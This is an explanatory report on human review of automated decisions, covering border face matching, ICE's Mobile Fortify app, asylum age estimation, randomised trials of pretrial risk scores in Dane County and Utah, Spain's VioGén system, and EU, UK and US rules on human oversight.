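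Desk officers are poorly placed to learn how far to trust an automated gate, because they see the honest people whom the software has wrongly rejected but not the impostors it has accepted. After a year in the job, an officer could reasonably conclude that the gate is too strict, even if its threshold is so low that lookalikes regularly pass.

In Hua's experiment, shorter viewing times reduced accuracy on mismatched pairs but did not significantly change overall accuracy. Port managers who judged officers by overall accuracy might therefore not notice that rushing them was letting more impostors through.

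### The EU Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps with an electronic record of when non-EU visitors on short stays enter and leave. Border posts began introducing it in October 2025, and it was due to be fully operational by April 2026. On a first visit, the traveller registers a facial image and fingerprints. On later visits, the system can compare the traveller with that record.

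Registration takes time. Corry's *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (2026) reports that processing times rose from 20 to 90 seconds per passenger. At that rate, a desk that could handle 180 passengers an hour would handle 40. In July the EU refused requests from airports and airlines to suspend the EES, but acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots", according to Corry's *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints* (2026).

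Until 6 September 2026, border authorities could stop collecting biometric data for up to six hours when queues grew too long. *No more opt-outs for airport queues* (Corry, 2026) lists France, Germany and Italy among nine countries that asked to keep this option. When it expired, Prague reported queues of two and a half hours and Paris Charles de Gaulle reported queues of 41 minutes, although early reports put the average wait at 13 minutes, according to *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY* (Corry, 2026).

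By mid-September the EU had allowed nine member states to delay full enforcement past the deadline, as Corry (2026) reports in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*. Cudahy (2026) reports in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* that the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" in early December.

The queues affect security as well as convenience, because they are worst when the officer's judgement matters most. An impostor may arrive with a stolen passport whose owner has never registered. If the officer and the software accept the impostor's face, the system stores it with the impostor's fingerprints under the owner's name, and later checks will confirm the false identity. A search of existing records may expose the fraud if the impostor has already registered under another name, but otherwise the first comparison is the best chance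 to catch it.

Once someone has registered honestly, the system makes it much harder for an impostor to use that person's passport. A lookalike will have different fingerprints, so the officer no longer has to rely on faces alone. The stored image can also be more recent than the passport photograph.

When a border post suspends biometric collection, it temporarily loses these advantages. The officer goes back to comparing a face with a passport, often with a long queue waiting, and a first-time visitor leaves no biometric record for the next officer to use. The same post can therefore operate two hybrid systems in one day, and an error rate averaged over the day would not be accurate for either.

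Counts of people refused entry would not measure the error rate either. Officers can refuse someone for reasons unrelated to the person's face, such as overstaying on an earlier visit or being unable to explain the purpose of the trip. Refusals could have risen after EES began because electronic records expose more overstays than stamps did.

### Face recognition on an immigration officer's phone

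In the United States, immigration officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify for face recognition on the street. The app searches government databases for an unknown person's face, often while officers are already holding that person. An e-gate, by contrast, compares a cooperative traveller with one passport photograph under controlled lighting.

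The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises a privacy analysis of the procedure by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of ICE and CBP. The officer photographs the person, and the app sends the picture to a CBP matching service. If the service finds no match, the officer can use the phone's camera to capture fingerprints and search with those. The person cannot decline, and the government keeps the photograph for 15 years even if it matches nothing.

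Officers take fingerprints as a backup when the face search finds nobody, so if the search finds the wrong person, the check may end before they take any. E-gates have the same weakness because a person reviews the software's rejections but not its acceptances. On the street, a false match could lead officers to detain a citizen because of someone else's immigration record.

The databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a search covered them all, a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 1,200 wrong matches. To get only one wrong match in every 100 searches, the rate would have to be about one in 120 billion. The software comes from NEC, which has done very well in NIST's tests, but a phone picture of someone who is in a car or struggling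 may be much worse than a visa photograph.

Accounts differ on how much weight a match should carry. DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, an entry in its public AI inventory, says the app returns "possible matches" and that ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models behind it. But Common Dreams quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that ICE officials called a match "definitive". According to Thompson, they also said an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app identified the person as an alien. This is a political opponent's account of what ICE said, not a published ICE rule. If officers do ignore birth certificates, they are discarding independent evidence that could reveal a lookalike.

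ICE had been using the app since May 2025, but in January 2026 the inventory still listed pre-deployment testing, operator training and an appeal process as in progress. Some of this may have changed, because FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July DHS generally filled in the risk management sections for its high-impact systems.

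A facial recognition result may do little to establish who someone is, as a court case in Oregon shows. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes an officer who photographed a woman during an immigration operation. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else. According to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, both names were wrong.

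The two searches returned different people for the same face, so the officer had clear evidence of an error without any skill at comparing faces. Two matching results would have been much weaker evidence that the identification was correct, because the same lookalike could come up twice. In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai stressed that an image search could not definitively establish identity and that only fingerprinting would provide certainty. The court's preliminary injunction concerned ICE's warrantless arrests in Oregon more broadly, including the agency's failure to assess whether people were likely to escape before officers could get a warrant.

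The officer's doubt about the first result was the sort of judgement human review is supposed to provide. But it came after officers had detained the woman, and the working conditions did not encourage officers to question results. Another ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

Scanning a face with the app can also correct an officer's mistake. In Chicago, agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, who had told them he was a US citizen but had no identification. They scanned his face, confirmed his citizenship and released him, according to a complaint by Illinois and Chicago described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. Gutierrez said the agents admitted he had been telling the truth, International Business Times UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* reports.

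The scan probably shortened his detention but did not prevent it, and it could help him only because the government already had a usable record of his face. A citizen whose picture is missing or badly out of date might get no match. This does not show whether someone is a citizen, but it could look suspicious to an officer who expects the app to identify everyone.

These cases came to light through lawsuits and journalism, so they cannot show how often the app is wrong. WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app 100,000 times, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. If one use in 1,000 had named the wrong person, that would be 100 cases, and most of those people might never have learned what the officer saw on the phone.

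*ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to offer a similar app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. An app that CBP launched for local police in 2025 gave officers an instruction after a scan, either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Such an instruction leaves the officer even less to assess than a name and a photograph, which the officer can at least compare with the person standing there.

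### Estimating an asylum seeker's age

British border officials sometimes have to judge whether an asylum seeker who claims to be a child is under 18, because many arrive without reliable documents. In this initial decision, officials treat someone as an adult if their appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest an age significantly over 18. In other doubtful cases, social workers carry out a fuller assessment.

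In July 2025 the Home Office announced that it would test facial age estimation, which uses software to estimate a person's age from a photograph, and said the method could become part of the assessment process during 2026. It planned for the software to assist officials, who already judge age largely by eye.

Unlike face matching, age estimation has no second photograph to compare. The software learns from pictures of people of known age, but people of the same age can look several years apart. Suppose its estimates are right on average but vary around the true age with a standard deviation of four years. The table shows how often it would classify people as adults under two rules.

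| True age | Estimated at 18 or over | Estimated at 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31% | 1% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 69% | 11% |
| 25 | 96% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 89% |

A cut-off of 18 would classify four in ten 17-year-olds as adults. Raising it to 25 would protect nearly all of them but leave most 20-year-olds for social workers to assess. The choice depends on how an agency weighs the harm of placing a child among adults, perhaps in detention, against the harm of placing an adult among children.

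An official's opinion may add little to the software's age estimate, because both rely on appearance. A beard or a face worn by hardship could make a 16-year-old boy look older to both. As with averaged face-matching judgements, combining the two is least useful when they contain the same mistakes. Social workers can also consider a person's history and behaviour over time, which a photograph does not show.

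The Home Office can test the software on people with reliable birth records, but those people may differ from asylum seekers in nationality, health and experience. It could instead compare the software's age estimates with social workers' decisions, but that would measure agreement between two uncertain judgements. If the software estimates 21 and a social worker decides on 17, the disagreement alone does not show which is closer to the person's real age. A birth certificate found months later might resolve this, but people who can eventually obtain one may not be typical of those who cannot.

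## Risk scores tested on real police and court decisions

Courts in Wisconsin and Utah have tested a hybrid decision system on thousands of real cases, choosing at random whether the judge saw the machine's risk score. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely someone is to do something in future, such as commit a crime or miss a court date. The trials show how professionals respond to a machine's output when a wrong decision has real consequences, although they did not involve faces.

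When an officer checks a face match, the two photographs already either show the same person or do not. A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, and the decision it informs can change the outcome. Defendants cannot burgle houses while they are in jail, but those who lose their jobs while there may be more likely to steal after release.

Risk scores are also much less accurate than face recognition. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial risk scores with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. If the scores follow bell curves, these AUCs correspond to a d′ of about 0.5 to 0.9. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers reached a d′ of 1.24 on the closest lookalike faces. Most risk scores in use seem to rely on older statistical formulas instead of machine learning.

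### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 arrested people and releases the other 70, of whom 14 commit a new offence. Those 14 releases were mistakes in hindsight, but nobody can know how many of the 30 jailed people would have offended if released. The judge's total number of mistakes could therefore be anywhere from 14, if all 30 would have offended, to 44, if none would have.

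This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The problem also makes it hard to show that a score would do better than the judge. If the score would have released ten of the 30, there is no record of what those ten would have done. Researchers can't assume that they would have behaved like the 70, because the judge presumably jailed the people who seemed most dangerous.

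A randomised trial solves part of the problem. For example, a judge could decide the cases of 100 people without seeing risk scores, then those of another 100 with the scores. People would be assigned to the two groups at random.

| Result | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 56 | 63 |
| Released, new offence | 14 | 17 |
| Jailed | 30 | 20 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With the score, the judge released seven more of these people and so jailed seven fewer unnecessarily, whatever their total number. The judge also released three more people who offended. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the score prevented four mistakes overall.

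In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove this result in general form. The method gives the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the score, but not the error rates themselves.

### The trial in Dane County

When police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest someone, a judicial officer soon holds a hearing. This officer, whom the researchers call the judge, can release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require a cash deposit as bail. The choice doesn't fully determine who leaves jail, since some people pay the bail and others stay in custody despite a signature bond, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

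The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how cases were randomised. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family.

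PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in which the Public Safety Assessment seems to have settled a doubtful case. A man accused of attacking his fiancée had other charges pending and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in bail, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The court official called it a "close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

The first analysis covered 1,891 first arrests from the first year. The table shows how often the judge set cash bail in these cases, using figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues.

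| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see the PSA | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge set bail about as often with the PSA as without it, but for a slightly different set of people. The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without it and 24.5% with it. When the judge saw a recommendation for bail, he or she still gave a signature bond to nearly half of the people.

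The final results are in the same direction. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people who scored 5 for risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the drop in signature bonds was matched by a rise in bail of $500 or less.

These changes in decisions had no detectable effect on new crimes, which occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. The trial also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

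The first analysis suggested that the PSA might widen the gap between men and women by making the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards riskier men. The evidence was weak, as the judge set bail for 41 of 196 women without the PSA and 33 of 204 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the decisions changed but the outcomes did not

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores.

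The second is that bail changed few people's behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court if given a signature bond but not if given bail, and that the rest would behave the same way after either decision. Suppose the PSA changed the decision for 13% of people, as it did for signature bonds among those who scored 5. If 5% of them responded to bail, the outcome would change for only about one person in 150, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

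A better prediction of who will offend would not solve the second problem. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four groups:

- people who would stay out of trouble with or without bail
- people whom bail would stop from offending
- people who would offend either way
- people who would offend only if the judge set bail, perhaps because the cost put them under financial strain

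A perfect risk score would rate the second and third groups as equally dangerous, because it predicts only what people would do without bail. But bail prevents crime only in the second group. A judge who followed such a score would demand money from the third group without preventing any crime.

In Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Dane County announced that it would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The trial's final results came four years later. The trial found no harm from the PSA, but giving it to every eligible defendant removed the comparison group for any later test.

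### Comparing the judge, the score and the two together

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the first-year data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. They counted two kinds of mistake: setting bail for someone who would have attended court and not offended on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then offended or missed court. The comparison relies on several assumptions.

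- Chance decides which cases come with the PSA. The rule about even and odd case numbers makes this credible.
- The PSA affects people's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and bail. This would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and they acted differently as a result. It would also fail if the PSA led the judge to order closer monitoring, which the analysis leaves out.
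- Seeing the PSA in one case does not affect decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge could still learn from the printouts which criminal records score badly and apply the lesson in cases without one.
- Whether a decision is right depends only on what the person would do on a signature bond. Bail for someone who would offend therefore counts as correct even if it would not have stopped them.

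The last assumption is the most questionable, because few people seem to respond to bail. The results measure how well each system identified people who would cause trouble, but not how much trouble it prevented.

Seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. The PSA never decided a case alone, but the researchers knew its recommendation for every defendant, so they could calculate a range for how well it would have done.

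In the first-year figures on violent crime, for example, 705 of the 943 people whose judge did not see the PSA received a signature bond, and 36 of those 705 later committed a violent crime. The PSA recommended bail for 195 of the 705. At least 159 of those 195 were not violent, so by this measure bail would have been unnecessary for them. The judge also set bail for 89 people to whom the PSA would have given a signature bond, and nobody knows whether they would have been violent if given one. But even if none of them would have been, and the judge was therefore wrong about all 89, the PSA alone would have made at least 159 − 36 − 89 = 34 more mistakes than the judge.

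This is a severe test of the PSA, which may have recommended bail to prevent missed court dates or non-violent crimes. But Ben-Michael and colleagues also found more unnecessary bail under the PSA alone when they used those outcomes. They then varied the weight they gave unnecessary bail, from a hundredth as bad as a wrong release to 100 times as bad. The PSA alone was never clearly better than the judge, although the comparison was inconclusive at some weights.

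They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It too set more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Newer models are far more capable, but they might not predict behaviour much better from the same few facts about each person.

Showing the PSA selectively would have helped only a little. The best rule the researchers found was to show it only for people with the violence warning and fairly high scores on the other two scales. That rule would have prevented about one mistake per 100 cases, compared with never showing the PSA.

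These findings need confirmation elsewhere. The data covered about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the original analysis concerned a single judge. A judge who already sorted people well would have had less to gain from the PSA than an average one. The paper's simulations divide the Dane County cases among several imaginary judges to examine how a trial's design can change the effect it measures.

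### When judges override a score

The Utah trial tested the same score in a very different setting, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. The trial randomised defendants instead of cases. Imai, Shin and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests.

In Dane County, the judge was usually more lenient than the PSA when they disagreed. Judges in Utah were much stricter. They set bail for about 80% of the people the PSA recommended releasing when the judges hadn't seen its recommendation, and about 72% when they had. Overall, the share of decisions that went against the recommendation fell from 58% to 52%. The PSA increased agreement by about six percentage points in both places, even though the judges had tended to disagree with it in opposite directions.

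The PSA had some predictive value in Utah. Among people released by judges who had not seen it, 17% of those with a PSA recommendation against release were rearrested within two years, compared with 10% of those with a recommendation for release. Still, more than four in five people in the first group were not rearrested in that time.

Override rates alone cannot show whether judges were right to disagree with a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override the scores, but that there is little evidence on when this improves their decisions. They conclude that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

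Researchers can evaluate overrides by comparing strict and lenient judges. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, both kinds of judge see similar defendants, so the people a lenient judge releases give some idea of what those jailed by a strict judge would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used this approach in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Dane County's judge may have resembled this minority, or the PSA may have been easier to outperform.

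Judges can also treat groups unequally when they override a score. Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. This disparity arose when judges departed from the score, so a score that treated the two groups alike would not have prevented it.

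### Police and domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a questionnaire about the violence, the aggressor and the woman's circumstances, and the system calculates a risk level. The officer can raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, an organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms, reported in a 2022 audit that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases.

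The one-way rule makes sense if leaving a woman unprotected is much worse than protecting one who doesn't need it. But it lets officers correct only risk levels that are too low, and the 95% figure suggests that they seldom do. That figure alone does not prove automation bias, since officers should accept most levels if the tool is usually right.

In 2024 The New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These figures show that a low rating can be a poor reason to withhold protection, but they do not give an error rate. Most women receive low ratings, so many of the killings would fall in those groups even if the score were useful.

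Selective labels also make high ratings hard to check. If police guard a woman closely and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. The 2025 revision, VioGén 2, removed the lowest of the five risk levels. This should reduce the harm from some underestimates, but it does not make officers better at noticing them.

### Untrained people and bad predictions

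Estévez Almenzar also ran the experiments on good and bad machine advice with predictions of violent reoffending. Participants read 23 items from the risk assessment tool RisCanvi about an imprisoned person, and again made their own prediction before seeing the machine's suggestion. As with faces, inaccurate advice had a disproportionate influence when the task was difficult.

The thesis points to unfamiliarity as well as difficulty. Most people look at faces every day, but few have had to predict from a file whether a prisoner will be violent, so they may lack the confidence to reject bad advice even in a case the researchers classed as easy. Judges have more experience, which may partly explain why they override scores so often. But they seldom learn whether someone they jailed would have offended, so experience may increase their confidence more than their skill.

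### What carries over to face matching

The trials show that a machine's output can change decisions without improving outcomes. After redesigning the screen of its face recognition software, a police force could find that officers agree with the software more often, and still not know whether they make fewer mistakes. Randomly choosing which cases come with the software's output would help to answer that question for face recognition too.

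An officer comparing two photographs probably does not have the advantage that the judge had over the PSA. The PSA used only a person's age and criminal history, while the judge could also read about the incident and hear from lawyers. The officer has little information that face-matching software lacks and is usually less accurate, so overriding the software is more likely to be a mistake.

Officials who saw the machine's output also overrode it at different rates: about 5% of cases in Spain, 24% in Dane County and 52% in Utah. Part of the variation probably comes from local habits and rules, so a border agency could not use any of these figures to predict how often its own officers would disagree with a gate's result.

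Face recognition has a milder version of the selective labels problem, as the 16 rejected alerts in the London trials showed. Rejecting an alert does not change who the person is, so police can use volunteers with known identities to count how often operators reject correct alerts. A court cannot run a similar test to find out how a defendant it keeps in jail would have behaved if released.

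## Laws that require a person to check

Several laws now require a person to check a machine's answer before police or border staff act on it. They set only general requirements for that person, such as training or the authority to disagree. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is among the most detailed, but it sets no minimum share of false matches that a reviewer must catch.

### What the AI Act asks of a reviewer

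The AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. Watchlist cameras and searches of custody photographs fall into this category. It excludes passport gates that only check whether a traveller is the passport's owner, so the rules below mostly do not apply to e-gates.

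Article 14 is aimed mainly at the company that makes the system. The company must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
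- stop the system

Under Article 26, the agency using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For someone reviewing camera alerts, this could mean a course on what similarity scores mean, a screen showing both faces, a button for rejecting the alert and a warning that people tend to agree with machines. An agency could provide all of this and its reviewers could still miss many false alerts. The warning may do little, since Fysh and Bindemann warned the students in their study and wrong labels still misled them.

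Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's introductory notes allow the system's operator to be one of the two. The Act does not specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore needs a law to rely on before it can skip the second reviewer. But the exemption is open to the agencies most likely to use these systems.

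### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each accept 20% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false matches. The second reviewer therefore catches four fifths of the errors that the first one let through.

The errors will probably be related, because some strangers look more alike than others. Suppose a quarter of the false matches are close lookalikes, which each reviewer accepts 65% of the time, and each accepts only 5% of the rest. Each reviewer still accepts 20% overall, but the share that both accept is

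0.25 × 0.65² + 0.75 × 0.05² = 0.1075, or about 11%

even if the two never speak to each other.

The second reviewer may also know that the first said "match". If knowing this shifted the second reviewer's cut-off as much as a "same" label did in the experiment by Howard and colleagues, acceptance would rise from 65% to about 72% for the lookalikes and from 5% to about 7.5% for the other false matches.

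| Second reviewer | False matches that both accept |
|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the first reviewer's | 4% |
| Finds the same pairs hard | 11% |
| Finds the same pairs hard and knows the first answer | 12% |
| Always agrees with the first reviewer | 20% |

In this example, the shared difficulty does much more harm than letting the second reviewer know the first answer. The numbers are invented, and a senior colleague's opinion may be far more persuasive than a label in an experiment. Still, hiding the first answer would not make lookalikes easier to tell apart. An agency would probably gain more by choosing a second reviewer who is unusually good at comparing faces.

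A second reviewer also rejects some correct matches. The Met's cameras produced 2,077 alerts in a year, of which 10 were false. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts 20% of false alerts and rejects 10% of correct ones. One reviewer would let through two false alerts and reject about 207 correct ones. Adding a second would stop one or two more false alerts but reject about 186 more correct ones. A legislature could reasonably consider a second reviewer disproportionate, particularly as officers can still check the person's identity on the street.

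The balance is different in a database search. In the earlier candidate-list example, the imaginary reviewer confirmed 350 right people and 150 wrong ones in 1,000 searches, when half the wanted people were in the database. A second reviewer who accepted 90% of the right people and 20% of the wrong ones would leave 315 right and 30 wrong, reducing the share of confirmed matches that are wrong from 30% to 9%. If the second reviewer instead accepted half of the wrong people, because those people had already fooled a colleague, the share would still fall to 19%. A country that exempted its police from the two-person rule altogether would therefore lose the second reviewer where one is most useful.

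### Searches after the event, and when the rules apply

Under Article 26(10), police who use such a system to search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. They can ask beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect, if it is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception would probably cover searching custody photographs for an unknown robber filmed in a shop, but not looking for a named suspect in weeks of station footage.

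The same article bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely" on the system's output. It is unclear how much a person must contribute for a decision not to count as based solely on the output. The rule adds little if a glance at the two faces is enough, but it is a serious safeguard if police need evidence unrelated to the face, since they will usually have none against a lookalike.

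These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July and amended the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the new date applies to the agencies using the systems as well as the companies making them.

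The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to spell out how companies can comply. A company that follows a published standard will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements, so the Act's effect may depend largely on whether the standards require evidence that reviewers catch errors or only features such as a stop button.

One part of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes. When an exception applies, police still may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on an alert from the system.

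### Britain's planned law

The AI Act does not bind British police, whose procedures for checking matches come largely from guidance. On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies that use these technologies. A single independent body would take over the work of existing overseers and could enforce standards.

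William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked for much more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice, who will decide whether a particular use of the technology works, and which safeguards will be in the law itself instead of a code of practice. He had also seen forces run live facial recognition in different ways.

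The answers could matter more to a reviewer at a screen than the new powers. A code that only required "human review" would ask for no more than forces say they already do. The new body could go further by requiring records of each reviewer's decisions and reasons. The details should become clearer when the government presents its Police Reform Bill to Parliament.

### American courts and the arrest warrant

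In the United States, courts have mostly dealt with the question after an arrest or a search. Under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, an arrest requires probable cause, which is roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime.

On 6 November 2026, in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, the federal judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the decision allows a man wrongly jailed in Kentucky over a fraudulent cheque to continue suing the detective. Meredith refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they violated clearly established rights. He did not find that the detective broke the law, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

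A detective has to find evidence besides the match, and when applying for a warrant should tell the judge where the name came from. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have got the warrant if he had given a "full picture" of how he identified the suspect. The judge is another human check on the software, but can only question a match if the application mentions it.

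A murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, raised the same problem. Judge Richard McMonagle compared a facial recognition match to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause, and threw out the evidence from the resulting search, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The dispute continued, and NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert*, an April 2026 brief supporting the defence, argues that the detective concealed the use of face recognition. According to the brief, the search returned photographs of several people, but the warrant application gave the judge a single name and stated only that police "received an identification" from an intelligence-sharing centre.

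A rule against relying on a match alone also leaves open what counts as corroboration. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested for a carjacking, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The victim had picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up after the software's match, so police had more than the match. But such a line-up may only repeat the software's error. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams is stricter because it does not accept such a line-up as the only other evidence.

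Some states have written similar limits into law. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) lists a probable cause requirement among these restrictions and proposes special warrants for face recognition. Washington's 2020 law bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires that decisions with legal effects receive "meaningful human review", which it defines as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. A reviewer could meet that definition and still be poor at comparing faces.

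Other rules help people outside the police check a match. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must disclose any use of facial recognition in an investigation (Lesley, 2026, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*). The defence can then look for errors that the reviewer and the detective missed, though only once someone has been charged. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet would have police keep records of every facial recognition examination. It also calls for the software to reach a minimum accuracy in NIST's tests for every demographic group, but leaves the percentage blank for each agency to fill in.

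### Whether people can do what the rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the required oversight. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty or controversial systems and helping agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then to seek public approval. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, raises a related concern about who is accountable when police rely on systems that have no agency of their own.

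Researchers who met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, are more hopeful. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. They consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The overseer must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it, and the organisation must provide time, resources and clear responsibilities.

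The two positions overlap. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and they cite Green on the possibility that people sometimes cannot oversee a system at all. They also say that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. Their framework is therefore better read as a list of requirements for agencies than as evidence that agencies meet them.

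Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work, and the evidence on faces differs for each. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. An e-gate does this when it sends a rejected traveller to an officer at the desk. The officer doesn't need to notice when the software is failing, but never sees the impostors that the gate accepts.

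Error detection is harder, because the person must notice that a confident answer is wrong. Green's conclusion seems too broad for this task. The untrained volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues caught most false matches, even among close lookalikes, though they did not see the machine's answer and had no queue waiting. In the London street trials, by contrast, operators were allowed to reject an alert but often lacked the time to do so.

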